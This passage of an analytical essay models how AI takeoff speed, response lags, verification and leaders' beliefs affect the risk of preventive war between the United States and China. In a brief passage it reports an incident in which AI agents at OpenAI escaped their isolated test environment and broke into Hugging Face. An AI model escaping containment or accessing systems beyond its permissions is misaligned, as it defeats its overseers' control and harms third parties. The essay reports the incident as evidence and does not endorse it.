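Suppose the rising side's chance of victory goes from 0.5 to 0.95, the discount factor is 0.95 a year, and war destroys 20 percent of the stakes. Then d/(1 − d) is 0.25, and the condition holds when δ^T is greater than 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79, which is true for any shift shorter than about 4.6 years. If war destroys only 10 percent, the limit is about 8.6 years. If war destroys more than about 31 percent, the condition fails at every speed, because even an instantaneous shift is too small to satisfy it.

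The effect of speed is easier to see in the declining side's gain from attacking. The middle column of this table compares an attack at the start with the best peace the declining side could get, assuming war destroys 10 percent of the stakes. The last column gives the level of destruction at which the condition stops holding.

| Length of the shift | Least the declining side gains by attacking, as a share of the stakes | Share of the stakes war must destroy for the condition to fail |
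|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 30.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 year | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| 3 years | 18.3% | 23.9% |
| 5 years | 11.2% | 19.0% |
| 8 years | 1.7% | 11.5% |

A faster shift always makes attack more attractive, but the effect levels off. Shortening the shift from eight years to one adds about 24 percentage points to the gain from attacking, while shortening it from one year to one week adds only about 4 more. On these numbers, the incentive to attack is barely higher in a takeoff of a few days than in one of several months.

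The effect levels off because speed enters the formula only through discounting. During a slow shift, the declining side can enjoy many years of favourable terms before it has to accept worse ones. If the declining side values those years highly, the rising side can offer them in exchange for peace. A shift that takes a week and one that takes a month both leave almost nothing to offer. If leaders cared equally about all future years, only the size of the shift would matter, not its length.

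A government's patience therefore affects the result a great deal. With the same change in the odds, these are the longest shifts that still make war unavoidable:

| Yearly discount factor | War destroys 10% of the stakes | War destroys 20% | War destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 years | 1.1 years | 5 weeks |
| 0.95 | 8.6 years | 4.6 years | 5 months |
| 0.99 | 44 years | 24 years | 2.3 years |

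Patient leaders have more reason to fight a preventive war because they care more about their country's position in, say, thirty years. A leader who thinks mainly about the next few years will accept good terms now and leave the later losses to a successor. Chinese and American leaders often describe their rivalry as a contest over the coming decades, which would place them towards the bottom of the table, but it is harder to know what they would sacrifice for those decades.

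The bottom row also shows how much comparing one year with the next can understate the incentive for war. A shift from 50 to 95 percent over thirty years moves the odds by only 1.5 points a year. With a discount factor of 0.99, the one-year comparison implies that war is unavoidable only if it would destroy less than about 1 percent of the stakes. Comparing the first year with the thirtieth raises that limit to about 17 percent.

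Economic growth has a similar effect to patience. The calculations so far assume the two sides divide the same amount every year, but a takeoff would probably make the stakes grow. If they grow by 4 percent a year, a discount factor of 0.95 behaves like one of about 0.99, and the 4.6-year limit rises to nearly 20 years. Later years then make up more of the total, so a few early years of good terms are poor compensation for losing control of the later ones. Growth of 10 percent a year or more, if it lasted for decades, would outweigh the discounting, and the length of the shift would hardly matter.

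If AI slowly but reliably gives one country control of a much richer future, its rival may have almost as strong a motive to attack as in a quick takeoff, which weakens the case that a slow takeoff is safe. But governments may not value wealth in proportion to its size. If they would be nearly as content with twice today's income as with twenty times that amount, growth adds less to the motive than the formula implies.

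### Why war can happen when the condition fails

The condition is sufficient for war, since no peaceful bargain can last when it holds. But it isn't necessary, since the two sides may fail to reach a peaceful bargain even when one could satisfy them both.

The formula is cautious because it assumes the best possible peace for the declining side. The declining side receives every benefit until the shift is complete, and the rising side then takes only what it could have won by fighting. A real rising side might demand much more. In Fearon's model, it sets the terms each year and leaves its rival just enough to prevent a war, so it gets everything the two sides save by not fighting.

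In the worked example, a rising side that can dictate terms after the shift leaves its rival with only (1 − pH)(1 − d). The declining side then prefers to attack if

(1 − pL)(1 − d) > 1 − δ^T + δ^T(1 − pH)(1 − d)

This holds for shifts shorter than about 9.2 years, twice the earlier limit, if war destroys 20 percent of the stakes, and for shifts shorter than about 5.1 years if war destroys half. The earlier condition can never hold if war destroys half or more of the stakes, however large or fast the shift, because the two sides' claims could not add up to more than the whole even if each side were certain to win when it was strongest.

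The choice between these assumptions matters most for very destructive wars. If war would destroy 90 percent of the stakes, the declining side could expect to keep 5 percent by fighting now and half a percent by submitting to a rival that took everything it could. By this calculation, it fights if the shift takes less than about eleven months. This is hard to believe as a prediction about governments, since most leaders would probably hope that their rival would be kinder than it had to be. But the calculation does show why a leader who expects tolerable treatment under a dominant rival has a far weaker motive to attack than one who expects to lose everything.

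An advantage in striking first would also make war more likely. Fearon compares two states in this position to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each gain by shooting the other in the back. If attacking first improves a side's odds by more than the combined costs of war, no peace is stable, even when neither side's power is changing. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders in 1914 apparently thought that striking first brought large advantages, yet they did not reason that one side or the other was bound to attack. He finds it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve.

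Even a small first-strike advantage can add to the effect of a power shift. Suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 3 percentage points. The rival's chance of winning is then 47 percent if the declining side attacks today, and 98 percent if the declining side waits and the rival attacks later. When war destroys 20 percent of the stakes, this advantage lengthens the limit in the worked example from 4.6 years to about 6. Cyberattacks might create such an advantage, since a surprise attack could exploit flaws that the defender would otherwise have time to fix.

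### What speed adds

The examples so far vary how long the power shift takes but keep its size fixed. In a real takeoff, speed would probably affect the size too. The same six-month lead gives the leader a 2-fold advantage if AI capability doubles every six months and a 64-fold advantage if it doubles every month. If that advantage translated fully into military strength, the leader's chance of victory would rise from 50 percent to 67 percent in the slower case and to 98 percent in the faster one.

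In the slower case, even an instantaneous shift makes war unavoidable only if war destroys less than about 14 percent of the stakes. In the faster case, a war that destroys 20 percent becomes unavoidable whenever the shift takes less than about 5.2 years. The size of the shift therefore matters more here than whether it takes a month or a year. The formula uses the length of the power shift, which could last much longer than the takeoff if new weapons take years to build.

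For a given change in the odds, a faster shift never reduces the incentive for preventive war. It gives the rising side less time to compensate its rival, so any bargain that fails at a middle speed also fails at a higher one. This is true whether the rising side takes only what it could win by force or dictates the terms of peace. If the declining side can strike as soon as it decides to, the commitment problem makes the fastest shifts the most dangerous, though only slightly more so than shifts of several months. The risk could peak at a middle speed only if a very fast shift interfered with the attack itself, for example by leaving too little time to prepare it.

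## Why a very fast takeoff may leave no time to attack

A government needs time to attack after its rival starts to pull ahead. Someone has to notice the change, leaders have to agree on what to do, and the armed forces or intelligence services have to prepare and strike. This delay is the response lag. If the power shift is over before the response lag is, the declining side will have missed its chance to attack, however much it may wish it had.

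The argument that the fastest shifts are the most dangerous assumes an immediate response. If the response takes a few months, the danger can peak at a middle speed, but only when the takeoff comes as a surprise.

### Writers who come close to the idea

Delaney comes closest when he treats months to years as the middle ground in which China would have both a reason and the time to respond. He stresses that the size of the gap matters, since beating China to superintelligence by a week would not bring American supremacy if Chinese AI stayed nearly as good. In a slow takeoff, China could reasonably expect to keep up by copying American advances or stealing models, so it would have little reason to attack. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, but Delaney thinks this would be surprising because progress has been so steady. He therefore treats a very fast takeoff as unlikely,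 but doesn't argue that it would be peaceful.

The Metasophist also expects less war in very fast and very slow takeoffs, though more tentatively in slow ones, for reasons that have little to do with time. In a fast takeoff, a weak challenger cannot strike, and a dominant country that has fallen behind in AI holds back because it fears nuclear retaliation. The essay compares this to the period when the Soviet Union was developing nuclear weapons. Some people, including John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell, favoured an American first strike, but American leaders decided against it because of the consequences. For slow takeoffs, the essay borrows the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that arms races over quality lead to war less often than races over quantity. A breakthrough can change who is ahead in a race over quality at any time, while a country that builds more weapons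 than its rival may gain a lasting lead.

The essay never discusses a middle speed, so it only weakly supports the idea that risk peaks there. Fear of nuclear retaliation would deter a country in a two-year takeoff as well as in a two-week one. The essay also warns that in a fast takeoff each side would know much more about its own AI than about its rival's, which makes miscalculation likely.

Bostrom expects that a moderate takeoff could bring "geopolitical, social, and economic turbulence" as groups jockey for position. People would have some chance to respond, but little time to study the situation, try different approaches or solve hard coordination problems. They would have to rely on existing political and surveillance systems because they could not build new ones in time. In a slow takeoff, by contrast, countries that feared an arms race would have time to negotiate treaties and work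 out how to enforce them.

Bostrom's distinction between old and new systems suggests one way a moderate takeoff could be the most likely to cause a war. Countries already have missiles and cyber units, but they have no tested system for checking that a rival is keeping an agreement on superintelligence. A takeoff of a year or two might therefore leave enough time to fight but too little to build the arrangements that would make fighting unnecessary. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion himself, and he notes that upheaval might make people willing to accept more radical solutions.

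### A six-month response lag

A response lag is easy to add to the earlier worked example, in which the rising side's chance of victory goes from 50 to 95 percent and the discount factor is 0.95 a year. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is an illustration that comes from none of these writers. Suppose the rising side's chance of victory grows in a straight line over T years, and the declining side's first possible strike lands six months after the shift begins. At that point the rising side's chance of victory is

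0.5 + 0.45 × (0.5/T) = 0.5 + 0.225/T

and T − 0.5 years of the shift remain. If war destroys a share d of the stakes, no bargain can keep the peace when

0.95^(T − 0.5) × 0.95 − (0.5 + 0.225/T) > d/(1 − d)

If the shift takes less than six months, the strike comes after it has finished and there is nothing left to prevent.

If war destroys 20 percent of the stakes, the right-hand side is 0.25. The left-hand side depends on the length of the shift:

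- **One year:** the rising side's chance has already reached 72.5 percent when the strike lands. The left-hand side is 0.926 − 0.725 = 0.201, so the condition fails.
- **Two years:** the chance has reached only about 61 percent. The left-hand side is 0.880 − 0.613 = 0.267, so the condition holds.
- **Five years:** the chance has reached 54.5 percent. The left-hand side is 0.754 − 0.545 = 0.209, so the condition fails again.

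In the one-year shift, the declining side strikes too late to prevent much. In the five-year shift, it could strike in time, but the rising side can offer it enough good years to make peace worthwhile. War is unavoidable only if the shift takes between about 1.5 and 3.5 years. If war destroys 10 percent of the stakes, the range widens to about 0.7 to 8.2 years. In these ranges, waiting longer than six months never makes an attack more attractive, because the extra months of good terms don't make up for the declining side's worsening odds.

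There is a simple way to estimate the fast edge of the range. A war that destroys 20 percent of the stakes is worth fighting only to prevent a further shift of more than 25 percentage points. The whole shift is 45 points, so the strike has to land before 20 of them have gone, which is 44 percent of the way through. The shift must therefore last at least 2.25 times as long as the response lag, and somewhat longer once discounting matters. The full calculation gives these ranges:

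| Response lag | Shifts that make war unavoidable if it destroys 10% of the stakes | Shifts that make war unavoidable if it destroys 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 8.6 years | Under 4.6 years |
| 1 week | 9 days to 8.6 years | 16 days to 4.6 years |
| 1 month | 6 weeks to 8.5 years | 10 weeks to 4.5 years |
| 6 months | 8 months to 8.2 years | 1.5 to 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 17 months to 7.9 years | None |

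The response lag strongly affects the fast edge but, unless the lag is long, has little effect on the slow edge. Whether a takeoff is too fast for an attack therefore depends on who is responding. A government that needs only a week to respond could still attack during a three-week shift, but the shift would be over before a government that needs six months could act.

The result also depends on the assumption that power shifts at a steady rate. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff, with nine months to the crossover (when the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself) and three more to strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. Suppose the military odds stayed even for the first nine months and then moved the full 45 points in the last three. A strike at six months would come before any of the shift,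 and war would be unavoidable if it destroyed less than about 30 percent of the stakes, compared with 17 percent for a steady one-year shift. A late surge therefore gives the declining side more time to act, as long as it recognises the danger while the balance of power still looks normal.

A short takeoff can also cause a long power shift. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need another two to five years before it could disarm a nuclear rival. If that is right, even a takeoff of a few weeks would leave the rival years to respond.

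### From a band to a hump

Sharp edges at 1.5 and 3.5 years would be surprising in the real world, where nobody knows exactly how destructive a war would be. Suppose it is equally likely to destroy any share of the stakes between 5 and 30 percent. With a six-month lag, a two-year shift makes war unavoidable if war would destroy less than 21.1 percent. The chance of this is (21.1 − 5)/25, or about 64 percent. The same calculation for other lengths gives a smooth curve:

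| Length of the power shift | Chance that war is unavoidable if the first strike can land at the start | Chance if the first strike lands after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 0% |
| 9 months | 97% | 28% |
| 1 year | 95% | 47% |
| 2 years | 85% | 64% |
| 3 years | 76% | 63% |
| 5 years | 56% | 49% |
| 8 years | 26% | 22% |
| 10 years | 6% | 3% |

With the lag, the risk peaks when the shift takes a little over two years, rather than continuing to rise as the shift gets faster. The two columns show similar risks for shifts of five years or more, because the six-month lag is a small part of that time.

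Uncertainty about the lag also makes the risk of war rise and fall more gradually as the shift gets longer. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of the stakes, and the lag is equally likely to be a week, a month, six months or a year. The chance that war is unavoidable is then 25 percent for a one-month shift, 50 percent for a six-month shift and 75 percent for a two-year shift. It falls to 50 percent for a four-year shift and to zero for a five-year shift.

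These figures are the chances that no bargain could satisfy both sides, not forecasts of war, and different assumptions would move the peak by years. The calculation also keeps the power shift fixed at 45 points. If a slow takeoff let China keep up, as Delaney suggests, the shift would be smaller and the risk at the slow end would be lower still.

### Attacks before the takeoff begins

A government that sees a takeoff coming can start preparing an attack before the takeoff begins. If it needs six months to prepare and has six months' warning, it can strike on the first day of the takeoff. The response lag then makes no difference, the lower limit on dangerous speeds disappears, and the risk again rises with speed, as in the middle column of the table.

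A very fast takeoff is safer only because it is more likely to take the declining side by surprise. If everyone has spent a year expecting a two-week takeoff, the declining side has had plenty of time to prepare an attack. Even in a three-year takeoff, a government that learns of it only in the thirtieth month may have too little time.

Some evidence suggests that expecting a fast takeoff makes attack more likely. RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied preventive attacks and found that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect rapid change, according to *Import AI 430*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research (Clark, 2025). This fits the theory without a response lag, but it is not evidence of how often leaders would expect a fast takeoff before it happened.

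A middle speed can still be the most dangerous even when the declining side is likely to foresee the shift. In the table, a three-month shift makes war unavoidable only if the declining side foresees it. A two-year shift has a 64 percent chance of making war unavoidable if it comes as a surprise and an 85 percent chance if it is foreseen. If the declining side is equally likely to foresee both shifts, the two-year shift is more dangerous unless that likelihood is above about 81 percent. In practice, the three-month shift is probably even safer by comparison, because the declining side can notice a two-year shift in time to act but not a three-month one.

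A government might also have only partial foresight. If it were sure that a fast takeoff was coming but didn't know the year, it would have to choose between attacking now and risking another year of peace. Suppose that war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, and that a takeoff, once started, is over before anyone can strike.

- If the declining side attacks now, it can expect half of the remaining 80 percent, or 0.40 of the stakes.
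- If it waits a year, the rising side can offer it at most the whole of that year's benefits, which are worth 0.05.
- If the takeoff has not started by then, the declining side can still attack and expect 0.40.
- If the takeoff has happened, the rising side can secure 0.76 by force, which leaves at most 0.24.

With h as the chance that the takeoff happens during the year, waiting is worth

0.05 + 0.95 × [(1 − h) × 0.40 + h × 0.24]

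Attacking now is better only if this value is less than 0.40, which requires h to be above about 20 percent. If war destroys 10 percent of the stakes, the threshold for h is about 9.5 percent. A government would have to believe that a sudden takeoff was quite likely within the next few years to start a war to prevent it.

Real governments would have further doubts. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that America's rivals may not be certain that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. If the declining side sees only a 50 percent chance that the takeoff would shift power this far, the 20 percent threshold rises to at least about 40 percent a year. Rendall and colleagues also expect that policymakers without concrete evidence will tend to dismiss superintelligence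 as science fiction, which may reduce the risk of preventive war.

So the foresight objection does not remove the hump completely. In a takeoff of a year or two, the declining side can wait for evidence and still have time to strike, whereas in a very fast one it has to act on a forecast or not at all. Rendall and colleagues think that a nuclear-armed state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, but a takeoff of a few days would be over before anyone could establish that this was happening.

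Forecasts can also overestimate the speed of takeoff, and a country could start a war over a fast takeoff that never comes. Patell and Guest argue that a rival may take extreme preventive action if it sees American AI as a severe enough threat, even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before human-level AI or in the race itself. If the danger is greatest before human-level AI, the speed leaders expect may matter more than the actual speed.

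### What could shorten the response lag

A government can prepare much of an attack before it decides whether to launch one. Delaney suggests that people who favour deterrence by sabotage should have contingency war plans drawn up, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to stop a rival's AI development. Suppose that a six-month lag consists of one month to notice the shift, one to decide and four to prepare. A ready plan would cut the lag to two months. If war destroys 20 percent of the stakes, the shortest shift that makes war unavoidable would fall from about 18 months to about five.

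Bostrom thinks that in the fastest takeoffs, people could do only something simple or planned beforehand, which he compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase". A government that wanted to be able to stop a takeoff lasting a few days would therefore have to decide in advance what would count as a takeoff and how to respond.

Having a plan does not make the decision to attack easier. Delaney notes that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside current norms. China would have to rethink its foreign and military policy radically before launching them, and it might not do so in time. But leaders under pressure might cut this process short. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of human-level AI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought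 was available. Those who believed that the first country to develop it would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, but the exercises suggest that leaders could decide faster when they most fear running out of time. Skipping the usual procedures would also leave them less time to find out that a warning was false.

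Cyberattacks can take hours to carry out, although attackers usually need much longer to get into a well-defended network. A country that already had access to its rival's data centres might be able to disrupt even a takeoff of a few weeks. The decision would also be easier because, as Delaney points out, states already carry out cyberattacks on each other. A large physical attack would probably be slower, if it were possible at all. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch such an attack. Sabotage could therefore be most likely at a much faster takeoff speed than war is.

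Sabotage could also slow a fast takeoff enough to leave time for war. If a cyberattack held up a two-month takeoff for half a year, the declining side would have time to prepare a larger attack, and the leader would have time to retaliate. The delay might also give both sides time to negotiate. But if a government believed it had time for only one attempt, it might skip sabotage and begin with something more destructive. No evidence settles which of these outcomes is more likely.

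AI could shorten the lag further by helping the declining side interpret intelligence, choose targets and make decisions. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They suggest that automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state could, in principle, let an AI system watch for signs of a rival's takeoff and order an attack within minutes. The drop in risk at very high takeoff speeds would then almost disappear. But such a system could also start a war by mistake, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an adversary might manipulate it.

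Whether the declining side can attack in time depends on how long the power shift lasts relative to that side's response lag. If AI shortened the shift from two years to two months and the lag from six months to two weeks, the shift would still last about four times as long as the lag, leaving time to attack. However, the declining side usually has the weaker AI, so its decisions may not speed up as much as its rival's progress.

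### Whether the leader might strike first

The argument so far gives only the declining side a reason to attack. The rising side normally does better by waiting, since its chance of winning improves every month. But it might attack if it thought its rival was about to strike, or if it expected its advantage to be temporary.

Patell and Guest note that America's rivals might expect to catch up eventually or gain some other strategic advantage, which would make them less desperate to stop an American takeoff. But if American leaders shared this belief, they might become more aggressive, because they would expect the United States to decline relative to its rivals once the takeoff was over.

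The war condition can show how strong this motive might be. Suppose the leader has a 95 percent chance of victory after a fast takeoff, but its rival will be back to even odds in T years. The rival is now the rising side, and its chance of victory will go from 5 to 50 percent. War is unavoidable if

0.95^T × 0.5 − 0.05 > d/(1 − d)

If war destroys 20 percent of the stakes, this holds whenever the rival will catch up in less than about ten years, compared with 4.6 years for the original shift with no response lag. The leader's motive lasts longer because it can secure 76 percent of the stakes by fighting now. To avoid war, the rival would have to give the leader at least that much, even though the rival will later be strong enough to demand 40 percent for itself.

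The leader's response lag would also be short, because it would know about its own progress before anyone else did and could prepare an attack while the takeoff was still under way. Bostrom thinks a project with a decisive strategic advantage could disable its competitors and make its lead permanent. The leader might therefore attack even if the takeoff was too fast for the declining side to interrupt.

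*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND study that Clark discusses, supports taking this possibility seriously. It analyses three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely overall, but that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If this is right, looking only at attacks by the declining side leaves out the more likely danger, and the risk may fall much less at high speeds than the hump implies.

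The damage from such an attack would depend on how far the rival could still retaliate. If the leader could switch off its rival's data centres and block any retaliation, there might be hardly any fighting. If the rival kept even a small part of its nuclear arsenal, the attack could be catastrophic. The leader might also get what it wanted by threatening to attack, for example by demanding that its rival hand over its most advanced chips. Without those chips, the rival could no longer catch up, so the leader would have no reason to fight a preventive war. But the rival would be giving up its best hope of recovering, and would have to trust the leader not to demand more.

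## What rivals can see and what they believe

A very fast takeoff surprises a rival only if the rival misses the signs or doesn't believe them. Some signs are hard to miss, such as a power station going up beside a data centre. Others, such as a better way of training AI, may stay secret within a company. A government can also have accurate reports and do nothing because its leaders doubt that superintelligence would change the balance of power.

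### When the power shift is a choice

The calculations so far assume that the power shift will happen unless someone goes to war to stop it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. Their model has three steps:

1. One state decides whether to invest in a capability that will make it stronger later.
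2. Its rival cannot observe the decision directly but receives an imperfect signal, so an investment may go unnoticed.
3. The rival decides whether to attack before the capability arrives.

Suppose the rival is certain to detect any investment. If the resulting power shift would hurt the rival more than a war would, it will respond to investment by attacking. The state knows this and doesn't invest, so there is neither a war nor a power shift. If the shift would hurt the rival less than a war would, its threat to attack isn't believable, so the state can invest openly and the rival will tolerate it. War becomes likely when the shift would hurt the rival more than a war would and the rival might not detect the investment.

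A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how good the rival's information has to be. Suppose a successful investment moves a share S = 0.45 of the stakes from the declining side to the rising side. War costs each side c = 0.10, the investment costs the rising side k = 0.05, and an attack always stops the project. Let q be the chance that the declining side gets proof in time. If it attacks only when it has proof, the rising side's expected gain from investing is

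(1 − q)S − qc − k

The rising side gains nothing by investing when

q ≥ (S − k)/(S + c) = 0.40/0.55

which is about 73 percent.

If proof is less likely than that, the declining side can't safely wait for it. If it never attacked without proof, the rising side would be encouraged to invest every time. The declining side would then assume that a project existed and attack anyway. But if it always attacked, the rising side would have no reason to pay for a project. In the only stable outcome, the rising side sometimes invests and the declining side sometimes attacks on suspicion, which it is willing to do when it thinks the chance of a hidden project is c/S, or about 22 percent.

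| Chance of getting proof | Chance that the rising side invests | Chance of war | Share of wars fought against a state that had not invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 89% | 78% |
| 25% | 28% | 85% | 71% |
| 50% | 36% | 77% | 59% |
| 70% | 49% | 49% | 24% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | No wars |

As proof of arming gets easier to find, the rising side at first invests in arms more often. A lack of proof is then more reassuring, so the declining side attacks on suspicion less often and the rising side is more willing to risk arming. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely a state is to launch one against a rival that isn't arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

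The chances of war in the table are unrealistically high, mainly because the project costs so little compared with the prize. Raising the cost from 0.05 to 0.20 would lower the chance of war with no information from 89 to 56 percent.

A longer project gives the declining side more chances to find proof. If its chance is 10 percent a month, it has a 27 percent chance of discovering a three-month project in time and a 75 percent chance of discovering a 13-month one, so the rising side would not start the longer project. On these assumptions, the danger does not peak at a middle speed. The threat of attack prevents takeoffs that need more than about a year, and the danger comes from quick projects that the declining side can only suspect. The danger does peak at a middle speed if the declining side doesn't suspect quick projects at all, because it then has no reason to attack before they are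 finished.

This kind of deterrence would be harder to achieve with AI than with a secret weapons programme. American companies earn money from AI research at almost every stage, so China would expect them to continue and would learn very little from seeing that they were doing it. It would need to detect the particular work that leads to superintelligence. The two governments would also need a shared idea of which work was intolerable, and they don't have one.

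### What outsiders can observe

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project to observe. Satellites can photograph data centres, and large electricity supplies are hard to hide. *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"; Zhou Li, 2026) describes a 75-megawatt data centre in Finland that can hold 60,000 AI chips. That is 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so an observer who knew another site used a gigawatt could guess that it held roughly 800,000 similar chips.

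Released models are also easy to study. Zhou concludes that China is catching up quickly, partly because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in tests by Artificial Analysis. The developers of Kimi K3 and two other leading Chinese models have published their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so American analysts can download the models and examine them. Chinese analysts usually have less access to the best American models, whose developers keep the weights secret. But analysts in either country cannot tell from testing released models how far ahead a company's internal models are.

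The public learned of one unreleased model through an accident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own account revealed that the unreleased model was involved and was more capable than the company's flagship. Zhong Yan (2026) relied on that account to discuss the break-in in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Chinese intelligence may have known about the model before the accident.

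Automated research is even harder to see from outside. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. A satellite could not have detected this change, because it can happen without any change to the buildings or the chips inside them. Even METR's staff, working inside the company, had to estimate how much AI was speeding up its progress.

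The parts of a takeoff that could happen fastest are also the hardest to see. If AI improves mainly through software, capability could rise sharply on chips that a rival counted months ago. If progress depends on new factories and power plants, it will be slower and leave more evidence. This supports the idea that the risk of war falls at the highest takeoff speeds, because the declining side would have little time or warning. If that side waits for evidence before attacking, software-driven progress also lengthens its response lag, which moves the peak in risk towards slower takeoffs.

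### Espionage and verification

A well-placed spy could tell a government much more than a satellite could. Stealing a model would be better still, since the thief could test it directly and would also close part of the gap. Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. If they are right, the declining side would learn of the danger through the same espionage that reduces it.

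Better security could make war more likely. If American companies stopped Chinese spies from stealing their AI models, the United States would keep a larger lead and Chinese leaders would know less about it. In the model of hidden investment, a larger shift and a weaker signal both raise the risk of war. Companies still have reason to protect their AI models, since theft is dangerous too. They could guard the weights closely and still let outside experts measure what the models can do.

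Spying can also create false confidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that hackers might secretly compromise a country's systems before a confrontation. The victim would overestimate its strength, and both countries might go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues add that governments cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capability are often imprecise, so two governments with the same information could disagree about who is ahead.

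Rivals could cooperate on verification instead of spying on each other, but the tools for it are not ready. A RAND strategy summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) urges the United States to develop ways to understand advanced AI abroad, including the computing power behind it, and technology to verify possible agreements. An agreement to limit computing power would be easier to check than one to limit research on algorithms, because inspectors can count chips. However, Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case counting chips would reveal much less.

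Negotiators also need time. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), observes that talks on a single global technical standard often take years and that countries don't recognise each other's standards for auditing algorithms. If a verification system takes three years to negotiate, it could help in a takeoff that lasts decades but would arrive too late for one that lasts two years. Bostrom's worry that a moderate takeoff leaves too little time to build new institutions applies here, and is one of the better reasons to expect the risk of conflict to peak at a middle speed.

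### What leaders believe

Even complete information about a rival's AI would not settle what the AI could do for the rival. The declining side has to consider both the chance that a project exists and the chance that success would shift power. In the example above, it attacks if

chance of a project × chance that it shifts power × S > c

With S at 0.45 and c at 0.10, a government attacks only if the chance that the project exists, multiplied by the chance that it would shift power, exceeds 22 percent. A government that is 90 percent sure the project exists but sees only a 20 percent chance that it would shift power waits, because the product is 18 percent. If it raises its estimate of the second chance to 40 percent, the product rises to 36 percent and it attacks. A change in belief can therefore lead to an attack, just as a discovery by its spies can.

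Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe, because a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might not want to admit it. Donald Trump has treated AI as a contest since at least July 2025, when he said America was "going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). In September 2026 he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Neither remark shows whether he expects a decisive strategic advantage or more ordinary gains, such as a stronger economy and better weapons.

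Some people in Washington are more explicit. Beall (2025), who was not a government official, told a House committee that the race is towards superintelligence and that any country that builds it under present conditions could create an existential crisis.

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", which makes American intentions harder to read. After he met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes the American announcement, which refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which refers to an "AI Dialogue". A Chinese analyst who took the American term literally could mistake a policy on ordinary AI for a plan to build something far more powerful. The two leaders talked about superintelligence again in Shenzhen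 in November but did not go into how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

American chip policy also sends mixed signals. In December 2025, Trump said he would let the American company Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which would be strange if he expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years. Brookings, an American research organisation, published a defence of the decision, which argued that progress in AI seemed to have plateaued. METR's later findings on Anthropic contradict that argument. The United States tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the November summit, but it could have done so for ordinary military or commercial reasons.

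### The *Qiushi* essay and Chinese views

Qing Yuan's essay, published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, is the clearest recent sign that people close to the Chinese leadership take extreme risks from AI seriously. It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* repeated the warning in a shorter article on its website eleven days later.

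The essay is uncertain evidence of government policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But other readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

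Qing Yuan describes the danger that humans lose control of AI, not that the United States uses a controlled superintelligence to dominate China. The difference matters for preventive war. If Chinese leaders mainly feared losing control of AI, they would share an interest with the United States in preventing it, since both countries would suffer. If they mainly feared American domination, the threat would be the United States succeeding in building a superintelligence it could control. Fear of losing control could still lead to an attack if China thought the United States was ignoring the danger and could not be persuaded to stop.

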